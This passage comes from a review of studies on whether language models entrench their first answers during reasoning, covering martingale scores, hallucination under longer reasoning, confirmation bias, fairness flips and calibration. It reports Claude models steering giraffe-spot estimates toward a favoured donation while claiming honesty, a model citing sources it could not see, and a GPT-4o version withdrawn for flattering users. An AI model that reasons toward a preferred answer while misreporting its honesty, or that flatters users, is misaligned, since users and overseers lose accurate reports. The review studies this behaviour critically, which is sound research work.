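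Tesser and Cowan's students ended up further from neutral on the side where they began, but the models did not. Opus 4's prediction for the student who exercised for nine hours fell from 7.2 to 5, the exact middle of the scale. Sonnet 4's answers began mostly in favour of being switched off and ended slightly against. By Tesser and Cowan's rules, neither change would count as polarization.

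## Studies of whether language models argue for their first answer

Comparing accuracy at different reasoning budgets mostly reveals drift. Other recent studies track a model's first view, or its confidence, as it reasons. The closest counterpart to the mere thought effect would be a model that leans one way and, without new information, ends up leaning further the same way. Most of these studies measure how probable a model rates a statement or which answer it gives, not how much it likes something.

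### Why a rational belief has no expected change

Suppose a doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that a patient has an infection, and orders a blood test. The test comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of others. There is a 76% chance of a positive result, which would raise the doctor's confidence to about 95%, and a 24% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 33%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by the chance of each result, is exactly 80%, the same as before the test.

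The martingale property of rational belief requires exactly this balance:

expected later belief, given a present belief of p = p

The doctor can predict that her confidence will probably rise, but the average change she expects is zero, because the likely small rise exactly balances the unlikely large fall.

The property also applies to someone who is only thinking, if each new thought counts as a result they couldn't foresee. If the man on the train grows more suspicious of people on nearly every journey, either he starts out with too little suspicion or his thinking is one-sided.

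### Turning the property into a score

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is the slope in this line, fitted to many questions:

change in belief = slope × first belief + constant

Suppose a model's belief goes from 0.8 to 0.88 on one question and from 0.3 to 0.22 on another. The changes, +0.08 and −0.08, differ by 0.16, and the first beliefs differ by 0.5, so the slope of change against first belief is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32.

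In this example the line crosses zero at 0.55, so a model with a first belief of 0.52 would move to about 0.51 and lean less towards yes than it did at first. A positive score therefore means that beliefs move away from the crossing point, which is polarization only if the crossing point is near 0.5.

The score also misses some irrational patterns. A model that raised every belief by 0.05 would violate the martingale property but still have a slope of zero.

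Errors in measuring the first belief push the score down. If a first belief of 0.8 is recorded as 0.85, the next reading will probably be lower because of regression to the mean. This noise makes entrenchment look smaller than it is, so it can't explain a positive score.

A bigger worry is that another model, usually GPT-4o, rates the beliefs. It estimated a probability before the first step and after each later one, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, which may differ from what happens inside the model that wrote it. If GPT-4o reacts too little to early hints about where an argument is heading, its ratings will rise predictably later, even if the reasoning never changed direction. Three other judge models and two people gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at between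 0.72 and 0.88, though the people rated only about 20 problems each. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results are specific to GPT-4o, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

### Which models and questions showed entrenchment

He et al. tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models, all now well behind the best models. The models forecast events from prediction websites, judged statements posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews.

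When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The published scores are for a single step of reasoning, so small values can add up over several steps. As an illustration, the last column of the table shows where a belief of 0.60 would end after ten steps if every step followed the same line and the line crossed zero at 0.5.

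| Questions | Average score per step | Belief of 0.60 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.64 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.73 |
| r/ChangeMyView statements | 0.103 | 0.77 |

The r/ChangeMyView result is the closest described here to the human effect, because the statements are matters of opinion, the models received no new information while reasoning, and their beliefs moved further from the middle. But the study measured belief as the probability that a statement is right. A person's dislike of a colleague isn't a probability and may not behave like one.

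The three exceptions to the pattern all came from paper decisions in which the model was told to emphasise only arguments for its existing belief. That instruction should have raised the score, but the score turned negative, which makes the measure harder to trust on those questions.

Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with an instruction to be one-sided, and these differences were well within the margins of error. After He and colleagues adjusted for model and subject, the one-sided instruction was clearly worse than the other two conditions, which remained about equal.

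They also had two copies of a model debate each other from opposite sides, and concluded that debate reduced entrenchment. Their individual scores are more mixed. For forecasts, debate scored below zero in 12 of 18 combinations, but none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero. For paper decisions, debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18. A step in a debate is probably a whole speech, so scores for debate and step-by-step reasoning may not be comparable. Mercier and Landemore would expect debate to help, but the evidence here that it does comes mainly from forecasting.

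DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the group, was also the only one to score reliably lower than the rest. This could mean training on problems with checkable answers makes models less likely to defend a first view. One model isn't enough to establish this, and He and colleagues say they haven't studied reasoning models systematically.

They also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for flattering its users. On the prompts that can roughly be compared, it scored about the same as the version that replaced it. A model that agrees too readily with users doesn't necessarily hold more firmly to its own first view.

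### Whether entrenchment makes forecasts worse

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy. Combinations of model and instructions with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25.

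He and colleagues say this shows that entrenchment causes the loss. Their analysis adjusts for the model, the instructions and the type of reasoning, but they didn't vary entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. Moving outward can also improve forecasts that were too cautious to begin with. On paper decisions, they found no link between entrenchment and accuracy, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers.

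On questions with known answers, reasoning moved the models' beliefs slightly towards the truth on average, so they didn't generally reason themselves into error. The result fits the weaker claim that they would have gained more from reasoning if their updates had been less predictable.

### Inventing support for a guess

Thinking helps models less when a question asks for an obscure fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without web access, and told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

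More reasoning brought few extra right answers, and several models gave more wrong ones. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest reasoning effort as at its lowest and was no more accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

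Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% came from questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In the trace Zhao and colleagues print, the model is asked when a researcher received an honour. It first writes that the year was "maybe" 2005, then refers to the researcher's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could see, and ends up "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

The model makes a guess, adds details that would be true if the guess were right, and counts those details as evidence. Lu's participants similarly mistook their own guesses for facts they had read.

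Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace on average at low effort and 17% at high effort. They describe this as the answer appearing earlier, but that is true only relative to the length of the trace. If a low-effort trace has 500 tokens and a high-effort one has 4,000, the answer appears after about 230 tokens in the first and 680 in the second. The text after the guess, in which the model repeats it and adds support, clearly grows with effort.

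The evidence for rising confidence is weaker than the evidence for more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues inferred it from the wording of one model's traces and didn't measure it. The rise in attempts is an indirect sign, since a model that answers only when sure would answer more often if it became surer. But it might also answer more often because it has become less willing to give up after a long effort. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

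The model also began undecided, so it was not quite strengthening a first view. Kuhn and Lao would probably have called this articulating a position.

Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned more. On SimpleQA, their error rates fell by 4 and 12 percentage points respectively, and about nine tenths of the questions they stopped getting wrong were ones they now declined to answer. Extra reasoning seems to make some models more confident in a guess and others more doubtful.

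### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to explain why there were no extra right answers. When a model reasons without outside help, everything it writes comes from the model itself, so the text cannot contain more information about the right answer than the trained model already does.

A further result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about which is right, then

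chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂(m)

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person it has never read about. There are 366 possible dates, and log₂(366) is about 8.5, so with I = 0 the chance of error is at least 1 − 1/8.5, or 88%. This limit is loose, since a guess is wrong 365 times in 366, but no amount of reasoning can bring the error below it.

The theorem shows that if reasoning makes a model answer more of these questions, most of the extra answers will be wrong. It doesn't predict that confidence will rise, since a model with no information about the date could reason for an hour and still decline to answer.

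On a set of hard research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41% to 53% correct as it reasoned longer, and its wrong answers fell from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, it wrote nearly 20 times as much at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest, but it was no more accurate and its rate of wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of thinking from the effect of new information, as the mere thought experiments were designed to do.

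### Strong and weak first beliefs

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied whether three small models reasoned differently on multiple-choice questions when they were sure of their first answer. They first recorded the probability each model gave to each option without reasoning, and counted a belief as strong if one option had most of the probability. Then they had the model write out its reasoning and answer.

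They analysed one model, Mistral-7B, in most detail, using common-sense questions. When its first belief was strong, it wrote less, used more of the text to explain the option it chose, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. It was also more likely to end with its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Overall, reasoning lowered its score on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0% and raised its score on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

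These correlations don't show that a model's belief affects its reasoning, because an easy question may produce both a strong belief and a short explanation. So Wan and colleagues also swapped explanations between models. They gave Mistral-7B explanations by OLMo2-7B that supported a different answer from Mistral's. Mistral adopted the other answer in 83% of cases when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong.

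That is evidence of resistance, but resistance isn't always bias. Suppose one reasoner is 95% sure of an answer and another is 60% sure, and both meet an argument that is four times as likely to come up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. By the rules of probability, the first should still be 83% sure and keep the answer, while the second should fall to 27% and give it up. To show that the models resisted too much, Wan and colleagues would have had to show that the models' strong beliefs were right less often than the models' probabilities implied.

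The swap is also more like reading someone else's argument than thinking alone. The correlations are closer to the mere thought effect, since they concern text a model wrote using only its own knowledge. They show that models tend to keep strong first answers after such reasoning, but not that their beliefs became more extreme.

### Growing surer of whichever answer is winning

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tracked models' probabilities through their reasoning traces. They gave three reasoning models short descriptions of real people and asked for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the person earned over $50,000, would default on a credit card, or would commit another crime. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race, so a fair model should give both the same answer.

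The models answered every question with and without reasoning. The table counts the pairs.

| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning created 3,508 disagreements and removed 620, so the share of pairs with different answers rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. This is partly because about 59 times as many pairs began in agreement as in disagreement. Reasoning removed 90% of the existing disagreements but created disagreement in only 9% of the pairs that had agreed.

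Pan and colleagues then cut each trace into ten equal parts, made the model answer after each part, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". In the pairs where reasoning created a disagreement, both versions typically began with the same answer. The model became surer of that answer for one version, but switched to the opposite answer for the other and became surer of that. The average gap between the probabilities for the two versions grew from 0.02 to 0.84.

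The growth in confidence looks like entrenchment in the version that kept its first answer. The other version switched to a new answer and then committed to it, which doesn't count as polarization. So a model's confidence can grow with reasoning whether or not it argues for its first answer.

In some cases, reasoning changed many answers in the same direction. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B predicted that many defendants wouldn't reoffend. With reasoning, it changed about 28% of those predictions to say the defendant would reoffend, and it hardly ever made the opposite change. Something in the reasoning pushed the model towards predicting reoffending, whatever its first answer was.

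Pan and colleagues grouped the pairs by how they ended, which partly guarantees a widening gap in the pairs that ended in disagreement. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is prejudice. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the disagreements, but changing any single word can change the course of a long trace. Changing a word unrelated to sex or race would have shown how often that happens. The created disagreements split fairly evenly, with 1,638 favouring a yes for one group and 1,870 for the other, as one would expect from instability. There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B, which predicted a new crime for only the non-white version of a defendant in 269 pairs and for only the white version in 82.

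### A proof that confidence must grow

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a short proof that if a language model settles on an answer at the start, its stated confidence can't fall as its reasoning gets longer. The proof assumes that this first guess makes every later token more likely to support it, and that stated confidence depends on how consistent the text is with the guess, for example on the fraction of tokens that support it. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the guess, which is fixed.

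The conclusion doesn't follow even if the model never drops its guess. Suppose each step supports the guess with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the model reports high confidence only when at least 90% of its steps support the guess. After one step, it reports high confidence 80% of the time. After ten steps, at least nine must support the guess, which happens 38% of the time. The model is therefore less likely to report high confidence after ten steps than after one, although its guess never changed. The proof would work if confidence depended on the number of supporting steps instead of the fraction.

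The assumption of a fixed guess is also false for real models. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that models can revise a guess partway through. The model that Zhou, Rong and Lin misled with a planted hint usually recovered. DeepSeek R1 sometimes rejected correct answers it had already reached, and Pan and colleagues' models often changed sides. Still, Hu and colleagues reported that rechecking mostly confirms earlier steps, so the assumption may be a fair approximation for much of a reasoning trace.

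Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment mostly counts against the proof. They gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 47 trick questions and varied how much reasoning the instructions asked for. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, instead of staying the same. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly halved, from 49 percentage points to 25. The model remained badly overconfident, but it was most overconfident with no reasoning.

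One wrong answer to a logic question, given without reasoning, did persist with complete confidence after brief reasoning, as the proof would predict. But the experiment is weak evidence in either direction because only 42% of the responses, including those of a larger model tested only without reasoning, contained a usable answer and confidence rating. Hiremath and Hiremath note that an unsure model may be more likely to give an unusable response.

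Their other measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error, doesn't fit these figures. It sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. Yet they report 0.044 for the model without reasoning, whose overall gap was 0.49. Either the two numbers come from different sets of responses or at least one is wrong.

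### Thinking that made a model more willing to revise

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested how models handle facts that arrive one at a time. With ordinary words, a model might be told that birds normally fly and that Pip is a bird, and answer yes when asked whether Pip flies. It would then be told that Pip is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, and should change its answer to no. The researchers used invented words instead, so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about animals.

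Researchers compared how often a model was right after seeing a fact that supported its current "yes" answer with how often it was right after seeing a fact that defeated it. A large difference suggests confirmation bias. In the problems about general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right after 3.5% of defeating facts, 94 percentage points lower than after supporting facts.

Sadhu and colleagues could switch extended thinking on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

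| Type of problem | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| General rules and exceptions | 67 | 1 |
| Properties passed down a family of categories | 30 | 7 |

Thinking almost eliminated the difference. It also reduced how often the model stuck to its first answer in conversations about rules in which the right answer changed, from 48% to 3%. But thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will revise its answer. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had a difference of 67 points on rules and none on categories. Its output stated that the new fact weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but it changed its answer only 20% of the time.

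A model that always answered yes would look as biased as possible on this measure without having any attachment to its earlier answer, because the right answer is yes after a supporting fact and usually no after a defeating one. The order of the questions also affected the results. One Gemma model's difference rose from about zero to 26 points when it was asked how the new fact affected the conclusion before it was asked whether the conclusion held.

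These experiments test how models respond to new evidence, as Lord, Ross and Lepper's did with people, so they do not directly test the mere thought effect. They are still relevant to whether reasoning tends to defend an earlier answer. In Qwen3-32B it did the opposite, at least when the supplied facts contained a definite right answer.

### Reasoning towards a preferred answer

Models may also reason towards an answer they favour for reasons other than having given it first. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that nobody can easily check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate, but mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the number fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt didn't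 mention donations, so an unbiased model's estimate should fall on the good side half the time.

About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered the good donation, giving each model a score of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means half the time and 1 means always. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or about 58%.

In one trace, the good cause would benefit if the estimate stayed under 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million. It then lowered the number of spots per giraffe several times, bringing the estimate to 48 million, then 41 million, then 36 million, while stating that it was giving its honest estimate regardless of the bet. Averaged over many traces, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates moved up when a high number helped the good cause and down when a low one did.

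In most models, longer reasoning came with less bias, though these traces would lead one to expect more. The Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 were exceptions. Betley and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise because models tend to stop soon if their first estimate is on the good side and to keep revising if it is on the bad side.

Comparing long and short reasoning traces could mislead. Suppose half of a model's first estimates fall on the good side of the threshold, and it stops there. It keeps reasoning about the other half and moves half of those to the good side. Its short traces then all end on the good side, the maximum possible bias, while its long traces split evenly and look unbiased. Overall, 75% of its final estimates trigger the good donation, up from 50% of its first estimates. Further reasoning caused all of that bias, but the comparison makes it look as if reasoning prevents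 bias.

This explanation doesn't account for why Claude models were also less biased at higher effort settings, which the researchers chose before the model made any estimate. Higher effort may itself reduce the bias, even though individual estimates within a trace move gradually towards the preferred side.

In the giraffe traces, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned one-sidedly but didn't defend its first answer. It dropped its first estimate because it didn't support the outcome it preferred, and stopped once it had one that did. This fits Mercier's account of people looking for reasons until they are good enough, but the man on the train starts with a dislike. A closer match in a model would be a preference that becomes stronger as it reasons. Betley and colleagues measured how preferences affected estimates, but not whether the preferences themselves became stronger.
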